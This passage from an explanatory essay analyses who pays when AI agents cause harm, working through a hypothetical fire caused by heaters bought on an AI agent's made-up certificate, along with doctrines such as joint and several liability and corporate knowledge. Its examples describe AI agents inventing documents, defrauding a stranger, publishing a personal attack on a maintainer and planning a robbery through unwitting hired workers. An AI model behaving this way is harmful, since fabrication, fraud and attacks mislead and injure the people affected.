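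Ramakrishnan acknowledges that vicarious liability has the advantage of being able to cover purely financial loss. US negligence law generally doesn't compensate such loss unless the parties have a special relationship. This limit doesn't affect the shopkeeper, because a fire damages property. But if an AI agent defrauded a stranger to keep its user's online shop profitable, the stranger might have no negligence claim against a developer that had failed to test the model for fraud. Treating the fraud as if an employee had committed it would give the stranger a claim.

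Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence law. If a model did something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, a victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The shopkeeper could argue that inventing a fire-safety certificate is such a failure.

### How far ordinary fault rules reach

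Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI does not need a whole new system of liability, because AI agents are largely similar to traditional products and tort law has solved comparable problems before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, courts have found ways to deal with uncertainty about whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch would use similar methods for AI.

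Herbosch proposes some changes, including treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. US law normally holds manufacturers liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, whereas victims who claim a design defect often have to prove that a safer design was feasible. The change could therefore help victims considerably, if a court accepts that the software is a product.

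Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people who are exposed to one without knowing it, such as hospital patients. The shopkeeper is in the patients' position and could not have avoided the risk by choosing a different vendor. Herbosch thinks complex and opaque systems need more attention, as do systems that mainly benefit people other than their sellers or users. A seller that had to pay for all the harm but earned only a small part of the benefit might withdraw a useful product.

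Mukherjee and Chang keep the focus on human fault but propose new ways to prove it. Their "operational agency" framework uses three features of an AI system as evidence about the people who built or used it:

- The goals it pursues are evidence of what those people intended. A system that its developer trained to get around copyright protection suggests deliberate wrongdoing, while one trained to maximise user engagement at all costs suggests recklessness or negligence.
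- Its predictions are evidence of what they should have foreseen. If the software logged a warning, the company cannot easily say that the danger was unforeseeable.
- Its safeguards are evidence of whether they took reasonable care.

A graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved then shows how each contributed to the harm.

Mukherjee and Chang judge the safeguards with a formula from the US judge Learned Hand. A person is careless to omit a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a register check costs $1 per order and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that would do $1,000,000 of damage. PL is then $100, so omitting the check is careless. A vendor with thousands of customers would be able to estimate P more easily than a hotel group that has bought heaters once.

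The framework would work well for the ignored alert, because the alert is a dated record of a specific risk. It is less convincing when Mukherjee and Chang treat a model's training data as evidence of what its developer knew. Training data that covers much of the internet describes almost every danger, so this could make nearly any accident foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave courts to decide how far to take the idea.

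Mukherjee and Chang also argue that vicarious liability breaks down because an AI agent's autonomy prevents direct supervision. This overstates the problem when a company chose to make the agent autonomous. An employer that lets its drivers work unsupervised still has the right to control them and remains liable.

### Liability for people who could not have prevented the harm

The main objection to making a principal pay is that liability deters only those who can reduce the risk. Hotel staff, for example, cannot retrain a language model. Gabison and Xian note that users may be unable to detect a defect in an AI agent, or to fix one they find. Economists often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, which for a software defect is usually the provider.

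One reply is that users still decide whether to use an agent, and for which jobs. A hotel group that has to pay for mistakes may let the agent order towels but have a person order heaters. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* gives a related justification for agency law as a whole, that principals should not escape the consequences of their choices by acting through agents. On this view, the hotel group should pay because it chose to buy through an AI agent and expected to benefit.

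Another reply is that companies can pass the cost along by contract. The hotel group could demand that the vendor reimburse it for losses the software causes, and the vendor could demand the same from the certification company. The company best able to prevent the harm would then bear the cost, even if the shopkeeper had sued someone else. Gabison and Xian favour such contracts, partly because providers cannot predict how customers will use their agents. But a consumer has little power to negotiate one, and a promise of reimbursement is worthless if the company that made it goes bankrupt.

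The objection is weaker when applied to the vendor, which can change its product, but Ramakrishnan shows that vicarious liability may still encourage the wrong changes. A developer could make a dangerous capability safer by training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or by having staff verify users' identities before granting access. If the developer is liable whenever the model itself behaves negligently, it has a reason to prefer the training, even if checking identities would prevent more harm. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, so he wants regulators or neutral experts to check their work before anyone is hurt.

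## Dividing a loss among several responsible parties

Suppose the shopkeeper wins against all four companies in the purchasing case. The certification company is liable for the false report, the vendor for the careless approval, the hotel group for ignoring the alert, and the developer for selling a model despite knowing that it made up documents. The shopkeeper lost $1,000,000 only once, so the court has to decide how much each company owes and who bears the shortfall if one cannot pay.

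### Shares of a single loss

The problem arises only when the companies caused the same harm. As Kornhauser explains in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (2013), wrongdoers who cause separate injuries can each pay for their own. If the certification agent had also leaked the hotel group's customer list, that would be a separate injury. The fire can't be split into a vendor's part and a developer's part, so the court has to divide the loss by percentages.

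*Attribution of Liability* (Faure, 2016) says these percentages should in principle depend on how much each party contributed to the harm and how serious its fault was. There is no formula for them, and two juries could easily disagree. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a simpler test from outside the law, in which whoever accepts another's output is responsible for accepting it, and the owner of an AI agent is ultimately responsible for that agent. This test would put much of the blame on the hotel group. That is fair for the ignored alert, but it puts too little blame on the certification company, which was paid to check.

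Suppose the court assigns 20% to the hotel group, 30% to the vendor, 10% to the developer and 40% to the certification company. Suppose also that the certification company is insolvent, with no assets or insurance.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so a party with share s of a loss L owes s × L. The shopkeeper collects $600,000 from the three solvent companies and bears the other $400,000.

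Under joint and several liability, the shopkeeper may collect the whole loss from any one of the companies, but no more than $1,000,000 in total. A company that has paid more than its share can then claim from the others what they should have paid, which is called a right of contribution. Many legal systems also reallocate an insolvent party's share among the rest in proportion to their own shares. Each solvent party then bears (s ÷ S) × L, where S is the combined share of the solvent parties. Here S is 60%, so the vendor bears 30 ÷ 60, or half of the loss.

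| | Share of responsibility | Pays under several liability | Bears under joint and several liability with reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | 20% | $200,000 | $333,333 |
| Vendor | 30% | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer | 10% | $100,000 | $166,667 |
| Certification company (insolvent) | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Shopkeeper's uncompensated loss | | $400,000 | $0 |

Reallocation protects the company that the shopkeeper happens to sue. If the vendor paid the full $1,000,000 and could claim only $200,000 from the hotel group and $100,000 from the developer, it would bear the remaining $700,000. The Principles of European Tort Law, which a group of scholars including Faure drafted as a common core of European rules, therefore divide the share of a party that cannot pay among all those that can.

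Faure reports that almost all legal systems impose joint and several liability on independent wrongdoers when each contributed to the whole injury. The United States has become an exception. By 2016 most states made many wrongdoers pay only a fraction of the loss, especially for harm such as pain and suffering. But every state still kept joint and several liability for some cases, commonly those involving intentional wrongs, concerted action or environmental damage. The shopkeeper's recovery could therefore depend on which state the shop is in.

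Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on joint and several liability for groups of AI agents when they cannot tell how much each provider's agents contributed to the loss. Courts would then not have to hear experts dispute each provider's percentage share, at least until the providers sued each other for contribution.

The usual defence of joint and several liability is that all the defendants did something wrong, so they, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the risk that one of them cannot pay. Faure cites W. V. Horton Rogers's objection that this argument is weaker when a defendant is liable without fault. The objection would apply to a vendor that a court treated as its software's employer, since the vendor could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The developer could object instead that it is 10% responsible but would owe the whole $1,000,000 if the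 hotel group and the vendor also went bankrupt.

### Uncertain claims and settlements

So far the shopkeeper has been certain to win. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) show that the choice of rule also changes what an uncertain claim is worth. In their example, a victim has lost $100, two solvent defendants are equally at fault, and the victim has a 50% chance of winning against each.

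Consider, as an example, a victim who lost $100 and has an even chance of winning against each of two defendants. Under several liability, the victim can collect only $50 from each defendant, so the claim is worth $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, winning against either defendant is enough to collect the full $100. If the two outcomes are independent, the victim has a 75% chance of winning against at least one, and the claim is worth $75. If the victim will either win against both or lose to both, the claim is worth $50, as it is under several liability.

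The shopkeeper's claims are somewhere in between. If the heater did not cause the fire, the claims against the vendor, the developer and the certification company would all fail. But whether the vendor should have built in a register check has little to do with whether the developer trained its model carefully.

If each defendant's chance of losing in court is independent of the other's, a defendant with a small share of the fault can expect to pay more than that share. Suppose two defendants cause a $100 loss, one 25% at fault and the other 75%, and each has a 50% chance of losing. The first pays $25 if both lose and $100 if it alone loses. Each of those outcomes has a 25% chance, so its expected payment is $31.25, about 42% of what the victim can expect to collect. A developer with a 10% share would have good reason to fear this.

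Independent outcomes also make settlement harder. If the victim offers to settle with each of the two equally responsible defendants for $37.50 and one accepts, courts commonly deduct that payment from the claim against the other. The remaining defendant then has an even chance of paying $62.50 at trial. Its expected cost is $31.25, so it would rather go to trial than settle for $37.50. When the outcomes are linked, joint and several liability tends to encourage settlement, as long as litigation is cheap.

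Kornhauser and Revesz also point out that under joint and several liability the victim usually bears part of the burden of a defendant's insolvency, contrary to the common belief that the other defendants bear all of it. This is because the victim may win only against the insolvent party. If the shopkeeper could prove fault only by the insolvent certification company, the shopkeeper would recover nothing under either rule.

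### Why sharing a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it

Suppose four solvent companies each bear a quarter of any loss, whatever they did to prevent it. One of them can buy a precaution for $100,000 that would avert $250,000 of expected losses. The group would gain $150,000, but the buyer would save only a quarter of the $250,000, or $62,500, and end up $37,500 worse off. In general, a company that bears a fixed share s of any loss will buy a precaution only if it costs less than s times the expected loss it averts. In this example, the company would need to bear more than 40% of the loss to buy the precaution.

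This calculation matters most when any one of several precautions would be enough. Either the certification agent or the vendor's checking subagent could have checked the public register, so each company can hope that the other will pay for the check. Guttel describes this free-riding and the opposite case, in which one party's precaution makes another's more effective. For example, an alert is useful only if someone reads it. In such cases, liability can lead companies to spend too much on precautions.

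The free-riding problem is an instance of a general result about teams. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies how to pay people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each of them worked. Each member chooses how much effort to make and bears the burden of that effort, and the members then share the value of what the team produces. Holmstrom proved that if they always share exactly the whole value among themselves, no way of dividing it will lead everyone to choose the efficient effort.

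The main idea takes only a few steps:

- Efficient effort means that each member keeps working harder as long as an extra dollar's worth of output costs less than a dollar of effort.
- A member who looks only at their own pay will do this only if they receive the whole of each extra dollar.
- Every member would therefore have to receive the whole of the same extra dollar.
- The shares of that dollar must add up to one dollar, so this is impossible with two or more members.

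Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument covers only smooth payment rules and supplies a proof for the rest. Because nobody knows who slacked, a small fall in output must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each person from slacking. Those cuts add up to more than the fall in output, which is impossible under a rule that always pays out exactly the total output.

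The solution is to let the payments add up to something other than the team's output. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses add up to less than the output, so some of the value goes to no member of the team. Holmstrom saw this as a reason to have an owner who does not do the work, and suggested that firms with such owners have an advantage over partnerships.

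For accidents, the equivalent is to make each company pay the full amount by which its carelessness increases the loss. Four companies might then owe up to $4,000,000 for a $1,000,000 fire. Faure warns that paying all of it to the victim would give people a reason to bring frivolous lawsuits. Faure also describes a proposal by Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat to charge each company for all of the harm above the level that would occur if everyone took proper care. If this threat made everyone take proper care, there would be no excess harm and nobody would pay. A regulator might calculate a normal number of fires across all of a vendor's customers, but a court hearing one shopkeeper's case could not.

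### How a negligence rule can help

A negligence rule can restore the incentive without these extra payments. Suppose three of the four companies have taken the precautions a court would require. If the fourth omits its $100,000 precaution, it is the only careless one and owes the entire $250,000 of additional expected loss, so it buys the precaution.

Kornhauser and Revesz show that if courts set the standard of care correctly and everyone can pay, the only stable outcome is for everyone to take care. If several companies were careless together, their combined liability would exceed what they had saved, so at least one of them would do better to take care. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, had already found that well-informed parties facing such a rule would not be negligent.

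The rule avoids Holmstrom's theorem because the companies' payments need not add up to the loss. If they all take care and a heater still starts a fire, they owe nothing and the shopkeeper bears the loss. Combining negligence with several liability can weaken the incentive to take care if the court assigns part of the loss to careful companies. A single careless company would then pay only a quarter of the loss, so the precaution would again save it just $62,500. A court can avoid this by dividing the loss only among the careless companies.

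The court must also be able to see what each company did. The problem in Holmstrom's model of teams arises because only the members' combined output is visible. Good logs let a court treat the loss as an ordinary negligence case, but if a group of agents leaves no reliable record, the court can again see only the combined result.

Insolvency weakens the incentive again. A certification company with no assets has nothing to lose under any liability rule, and under joint and several liability its share falls on the others. This can start what Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose the vendor has only $400,000. Under several liability it could pay its $300,000, so it would have a reason to reduce that bill. Under joint and several liability it would owe $500,000 and go bankrupt, and a company that expects to lose everything pays nothing more if the loss grows. The hotel group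 and the developer would then have to cover the remaining $100,000, raising their bills to $400,000 and $200,000.

Neither rule is better in every case. Joint and several liability gives a rich company a stronger incentive to take care, because it can be made to pay for the harm its insolvent partners cause. Several liability can work better for a company that could afford its own share but not anyone else's.

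Joint and several liability also encourages companies to watch each other, as Faure notes, although this becomes expensive in a large group. A vendor could easily require a few approved certifiers to prove they are insured. But if its orchestrator were hiring agents from thousands of unfamiliar companies within seconds, the vendor could check their insurance only if their credentials included proof that software could verify.

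### When nobody can tell whose agent did it

All of these calculations assume that the shopkeeper knows whom to sue. Suppose instead that 100 companies each run a copy of the same certification agent in a shared pool. The copies pass requests to one another, none of the companies has made its copy check the public register, and no one can tell from the log whose copy invented the heaters' certificate. If one company owned all the copies, the shopkeeper could sue it without identifying the copy, but with 100 owners the shopkeeper would need an exception to the rule that a victim must prove who caused the harm.

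In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California examined several such exceptions. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later Sindell could not identify the one that made her mother's pills.

One exception is concerted action. Under section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person is liable for harm that someone else's wrongful conduct causes to a third party in any of three situations:

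- The person commits a wrongful act together with the other, or under a common plan.
- The person knows that the other is breaching a duty and gives substantial help or encouragement.
- The person substantially helps the other to bring about a wrongful result, and the person's own conduct is also a breach of duty to the victim.

A tacit understanding is enough. Courts have applied the rule to drag racers, for example. But Sindell's claim under this rule failed because the drug companies had only relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court thought that treating such imitation as a common plan could make almost any manufacturer liable for its whole industry's defective products.

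The pool of agents would probably fail the same test. Copies of one model behave alike because they are copies, so their similar behavior does not show that their owners agreed on anything. Even if the copies had exchanged messages agreeing to skip the register, a court would still have to decide whether their owners shared in that agreement. The shopkeeper would have a stronger case against a company that kept sending work to other copies after learning that they were inventing certificates.

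Alternative liability can apply to parties who had no common plan. In *Summers v. Tice* (Supreme Court of California, 1948), two hunters shot at a quail in the direction of a companion. A pellet hit the companion in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. It reasoned that both had been negligent and that both might otherwise escape liability.

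The victim must therefore show that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the harm. California courts have used the rule only when the victim sued everyone who might have been responsible, according to Justia's *CACI No. 434. Alternative Causation*, a jury instruction with notes. Sindell could not sue them all because many of the 200 companies were probably out of business or beyond the court's reach.

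This rule would work well for a pool of two copies whose owners had both omitted a register check. With 100 owners, the shopkeeper would have to sue them all, and each could object that there was only a 1% chance that its copy was to blame. If some owners had been careful, the shopkeeper would also have to rule out their copies. The Principles of European Tort Law would instead make each party liable in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm. If all the copies were equally likely to have invented the certificate, each owner would pay $10,000.

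*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which the court relied on in *Summers*, may be more useful when the companies control the evidence. A patient was injured while unconscious during surgery and sued several doctors and a nurse. The court inferred negligence and required the defendants to explain what had happened. A shopkeeper who cannot see inside a group of AI agents is in a similar position to the patient, although the companies may not know what happened either.

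For Sindell, the court created a rule called market share liability by a vote of four to three. It applies when several companies make identical products and a victim, through no fault of her own, cannot identify which company made the one that harmed her. She can sue companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the product. Each pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that harmed her. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

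The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it probably played no part in the injury. They also complained that the majority had not defined "substantial". The Supreme Court of California later held that a company with 10% of national DES sales did not have a substantial share.

Under this rule, a company whose copy of an agent had issued 5% of the pool's certificates would pay $50,000. Copied agents resemble pills made from one formula, but they are less alike because their owners give them different instructions, tools and memories. The rule's justification also depends on averaging over many lawsuits, so that each drug company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. A single fire doesn't allow that averaging, though it would be possible if the pool had caused hundreds of fires. The shopkeeper also wouldn't need market shares to sue the developer,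 since all the copies run on its model.

The California court also considered industry-wide liability, which a federal court had suggested in a case about children injured by blasting caps. The federal court found that the six manufacturers might jointly control the risk, because they made up almost the entire US industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. The California court declined to extend this reasoning to 200 closely regulated drug companies. A few AI developers that left their safety testing to a shared body would resemble the blasting cap makers more than the drug companies.

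### Dividing responsibility by stages

Yao also starts from section 876 as the closest precedent for harm that arises when a person and an AI agent plan something together, but does not claim that software can be a partner in the legal sense. Section 876 is about two wrongdoers who can both be liable, and when a user plans with their own software, only the user can be. Yao therefore relies on other doctrines to allocate the blame, choosing among them according to who was planning at each stage.

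Yao covers two situations besides those compared earlier to frolics and independent contractors. If a person controls the software step by step, it is a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. If the AI recommends something and a person carries it out, Yao compares that person to a professional relying on a consultant.

The consultant comparison applies to the false certificate. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A professional must question a consultant's advice, but can do so only if the consultant reveals the source of the advice and how certain it is. Yao would therefore put more of the blame on the developer if its product presented invented citations as retrieved ones, and more on the lawyers if the product included a warning to check them. By the same reasoning, the certification company's share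 should rise if its agent stated the certificate number as fact without giving a source, and the hotel group's share should rise because its staff had a warning.

One incident can also pass through several stages. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post. Yao treats the original instruction, the writing of the attack and its publication as separate steps. The operator's share depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer's or deployer's share depends on whether the system let the agent publish harmful claims without review.

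Yao would judge developers by a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires an agent to ask for confirmation before high-risk steps, show its sources and uncertainty, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the company responsible for the logs did not keep them properly, a court could presume that they would have counted against it, or require it to prove that it was not at fault. For the pool of 100 agents, this rule seems fairer than market share liability because logs are often missing through a company's own choice, whereas the evidence in Sindell had disappeared mainly because so much time had passed.

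Yao's method gives a court reasons to raise or lower a party's share of the loss, but no way to turn those reasons into percentages. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the method against actual judgments and that evidence will become more complicated when agents delegate to other agents. Each of Yao's four cases involves a single AI system, so the method has not been tried on groups like the one in the purchasing case.

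### Funds, indemnities and insurance

Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), propose a separate rule for each of three situations. When an AI agent makes its own decision on someone's behalf, that person or company would be vicariously liable. When human and machine contributions are inseparable, the law would treat the people and machines as a collective enterprise and impose liability on that basis. When many AI systems are so interconnected that nobody can trace the harm to one of them, a pooled fund would compensate victims.

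Such a fund would suit the pool of 100 certification agents, because the shopkeeper would not have to identify the copy or sue 100 companies. But equal contributions would make the free-riding problem much worse. In a fund of 100, a member that spent $100,000 on a precaution to avert $250,000 of losses would save only $2,500 in contributions. The fund would therefore have to charge more to members that run their agents without a register check.

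A legislature could instead put all the liability on one party. Faure gives the example of international conventions on nuclear accidents, which make the plant's operator liable and bar lawsuits against anyone else. If a statute made vendors of AI agents solely liable, the shopkeeper would know whom to sue and the vendor would have the full incentive to prevent accidents. But the hotel group would no longer have a financial reason to read its alerts.

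Indemnities, the reimbursement contracts discussed earlier, can achieve something similar among the companies themselves. If the vendor indemnified both the hotel group and the developer, it would bear the entire $1,000,000 loss. A $100,000 precaution would then save the vendor $250,000, so the vendor would pay for it. The contract could exclude losses that follow an ignored alert, which would still give the hotel group a reason to be careful.

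Gabison and Xian observe that such bargains work only after courts and legislatures have settled who is liable when there is no contract. If the contract caps an indemnity, it also protects the company only up to that cap. Had the vendor capped its promise at $20,000, the hotel group would recover $20,000 and still bear $313,333 of its $333,333.

Insurance deals with insolvency more directly. If the law had required the certification company to carry $400,000 of insurance, its insurer would have paid its share, and the shopkeeper would have recovered everything even under several liability. Insurers have begun to sell policies for AI. Yao cites one for small businesses that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026. Yao expects that product liability policies could cover some failures and professional liability policies could cover bad advice, but that an agent's drift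 away from its goals may need special terms.

A company with full insurance has less reason to prevent accidents, so Yao suggests lower premiums for systems that meet the Reasonable Agent standard. Bearing a quarter of the loss does not lead any of the four companies to install the precaution, but a company would install it if its insurer cut its premium by more than $100,000 for doing so.

Copied agents are harder to insure than hotels. Fires in different hotels are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for in a year. But if thousands of certifiers use the same model, one flawed update could lead to claims against all of them in the same month. Insurers may cap or exclude such losses. Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund would protect victims better than a finer division of blame when the liable party cannot pay or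 the loss is larger than the victim can recover.

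## Wrongs that no single agent knows of or intends

The shopkeeper has to prove only carelessness, but many other wrongs require a particular state of mind or an agreement. Fraud usually requires someone who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A cartel requires an agreement between competitors. A group of AI agents can carry out every step of such a wrong while each agent sees only a harmless part.

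In a variation on the purchasing case, the checking subagent searches the public register, finds no certificate and records this in its own log. A separate ordering subagent never receives that information and buys the heaters, and nothing alerts the hotel staff. Suppose also that a statute makes it a crime for a business to install heaters that it knows to be uncertified. The difficulty is that one agent has the information and another buys the heaters, but no human knows that anything is wrong.

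### How a group can reach a view that its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. They use "agent" more broadly than lawyers do, to mean anything that forms a picture of the world, has goals and acts on both. Part of their argument is based on a voting puzzle called the "discursive dilemma".

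Suppose three AI agents vote on whether to stop the heater order. All three accept that the order must stop if the law requires a certificate and the certificate is missing, and that otherwise it may go ahead.

| | Does the law require a certificate? | Is the certificate missing? | Must the order stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
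| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for stopping the order, and a majority still votes to let it through. If the group voted only on the reasons and drew the conclusion from them, it would stop the order, although two of its three members think it should go ahead. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would buy the heaters.

With three conditions, a group can do something that all its members oppose. Suppose the agents should buy the heaters only if they are certified, affordable and in stock. Agent A doubts only that they are certified, B only that they are affordable, and C only that they are in stock. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes on each condition separately buys heaters that every member would have refused to buy.

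List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule avoids the problem completely. A rule cannot simultaneously accept every consistent set of individual views, always give a complete and consistent result, treat all members equally, and settle each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes depart from what its members think on a particular question. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments can be its own, even though they depend on what its members think.

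On one account, a group is responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about what is at stake, and controls which option it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures even when no employee is seriously at fault.

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with companies. Both are non-human, pursue goals and affect the world, so both raise the question of whether humans must always answer for them or whether they could answer for themselves. List tentatively accepts that some AI systems could qualify as responsible agents. In high-stakes settings, List would allow autonomous systems only if engineers have built them to act on moral considerations or someone else has accepted liability for them.

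The comparison is weaker for sanctions, because a group of AI agents cannot pay a fine unless it is registered as a legal entity, as supporters of the A-corp propose. For now, a prosecutor has to show what the companies behind the agents knew.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so courts have to decide whose state of mind to treat as the company's. US federal courts count that of almost anyone who works for it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that made railways criminally liable when their employees gave some customers preferential rates. According to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, an options paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, lower courts then turned the decision into a general rule. Under that rule, a company is guilty if an employee or agent of any rank commits a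 crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the company had forbidden the conduct.

The rule would not convict the hotel group even if both subagents had been human employees. The checker knew about the certificate but did not buy the heaters, and the buyer did not know about it. Neither committed the whole crime, so there is no employee's crime to attribute to the company. If the checker had told the buyer, the buyer's knowledge would have been enough to convict the company. With software, a court would also have to accept that an entry in a program's log can count as knowledge.

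To convict a company of most crimes that require a guilty state of mind, English prosecutors traditionally had to find a guilty person senior enough to represent the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised cheap washing powder when it had only full-price packs. The manager should have corrected the display, but the House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior for the mistake to count as Tesco's own.

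This test made large companies hard to convict, because their directors seldom deal with daily operations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The manslaughter case against the operator failed because the prosecution could not prove that anyone senior enough was personally guilty.

Parliament has since widened the test, for economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes in 2026. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that a company is now guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. This applies even if the manager did not mean to benefit the company, and having good procedures is no defence. The 2026 change took effect on 29 June, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*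 (2026). By May 2026, prosecutors had not brought a case under the 2023 version.

Even the wider test would not cover the hotel group. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* defines a senior manager under the 2023 act as an "individual" with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, and Slaughter and May note that the 2026 act keeps the same definition. An orchestrator that handles all of a company's purchasing may have such a role, but it is not an individual. The hotel group's head of purchasing might qualify but did not know about the certificate. The outcome could change if they suspected that the logs contained such warnings and deliberately avoided reading them, because English courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

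The Serious Fraud Office warned the Law Commission that a company might arrange its operations to distance senior people from wrongdoing. Handing work to AI agents could have that effect even if nobody planned it. England also has offences of failing to prevent bribery, fraud or the facilitation of tax evasion, which do not depend on a senior manager's guilt. But they require a person associated with the company to have committed the underlying crime, so software acting alone would not trigger the offences.

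A legislature can instead write a special rule for one kind of offence. Under a 2015 UK act on equipment for printing items such as passports and banknotes, a company counts as knowing a fact about a sale if the person responsible for that sale knows it. A similar rule for AI could treat a company as knowing whatever reached the agent that carried out the transaction. That rule would not be enough in the revised purchasing case, because the ordering subagent never received the checker's finding. The rule would have to cover the records of the whole group.

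### Adding up what employees know

In a US case involving the Bank of New England, the trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that at once, using several cheques that were each for less. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the duty to report them.

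The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). The court reasoned that because companies divide their work into small parts, a company's knowledge of an operation is the combined knowledge of the employees who carry it out. The crime also had to be wilful, which is harder to establish by combining what different employees knew. According to LexPlug's summary of the ruling, "flagrant organizational indifference" to the bank's legal duties could be enough to show wilfulness.

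This approach fits the two subagents best. The checker's log records that the certificate was missing and the other log records the order, so a court that counted logs as knowledge could combine them. The court would still have to decide whether the subagents worked for the hotel group or for the vendor, a question that also arises in deciding who pays for their mistakes.

Other courts have been reluctant to extend the idea. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the individual officials behind a statement rather than at what the company's staff knew collectively. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to add up employees' knowledge to show that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money. It was concerned that a company could be liable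 even if nobody in it knew, or had reason to know, that the claim was false. The English judge Patrick Devlin had similarly written in *Armstrong v Strain* (1951) that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one.

Devlin's objection is persuasive for fraud, because deceiving people normally involves someone who means to mislead them. It is weaker when a company has a legal duty to put information together and act on it, as with the bank's reports. It is weaker still for subagents inside one product, because a vendor can easily give them a shared log and block any order that one of them has flagged, whereas a bank cannot have every clerk read every file. But agents may not use what is in a shared log. In Anthropic's experiment, most groups of agents failed to pool the facts they needed.

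Adding up everything in the logs could also attribute too much knowledge to a company. A large group of agents may record millions of details a day, and the company would "know" all of them, including connections that no reasonable system would have made. In its response to the Law Commission, the Fraud Lawyers Association supported adding up knowledge but proposed a limit that would help here, counting only facts that the company could reasonably be expected to know.

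### Looking for intent in the company's systems

The Australian law professor Elise Bant would infer a company's intentions from its policies and procedures instead of searching for a guilty employee. She compares this to inferring where people intend to travel from the map they use. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, judges in Australia's highest court used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). The paper suggests applying it to AI developers. A company that releases an agent with little testing and few safeguards could then count as reckless even if no individual in the company was reckless.

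Under this approach, the main question in the revised purchasing case is why the checker's finding never reached the ordering subagent. If the vendor had received complaints about lost warnings and kept selling the product unchanged, a court could infer that it accepted the risk. A court could not infer this from a fault that first appeared in this order. The approach therefore works better for repeated failures than for a single accident.

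Negligence is easier to establish collectively than knowledge or intent, because it is a lack of care, whereas knowledge and intent have to be present in somebody's mind. The Law Commission notes that in Australia a company can be criminally negligent as a whole even if no individual was negligent enough to be guilty, and that Canada has a similar rule for a company's senior officers. Splitting the facts among subagents therefore does little to protect the vendor from the shopkeeper's negligence claim.

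### Crimes spread over agents and unwitting people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. In one example, a user has an AI agent plan a bank robbery. The agent hires one person to rent a van, another to drive it to an address and a third to teach the user to pick locks. None of these "taskers" needs to know about the robbery.

An old rule of criminal law covers this kind of plan. A person who commits a crime through an "innocent agent", someone who does not know what is going on, is as guilty as if they had done it personally. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. He was guilty of murder and she was not. Splitting up a crime can therefore protect the taskers, but not the user who planned it. A tasker who suspects a crime and avoids asking may also be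 guilty.

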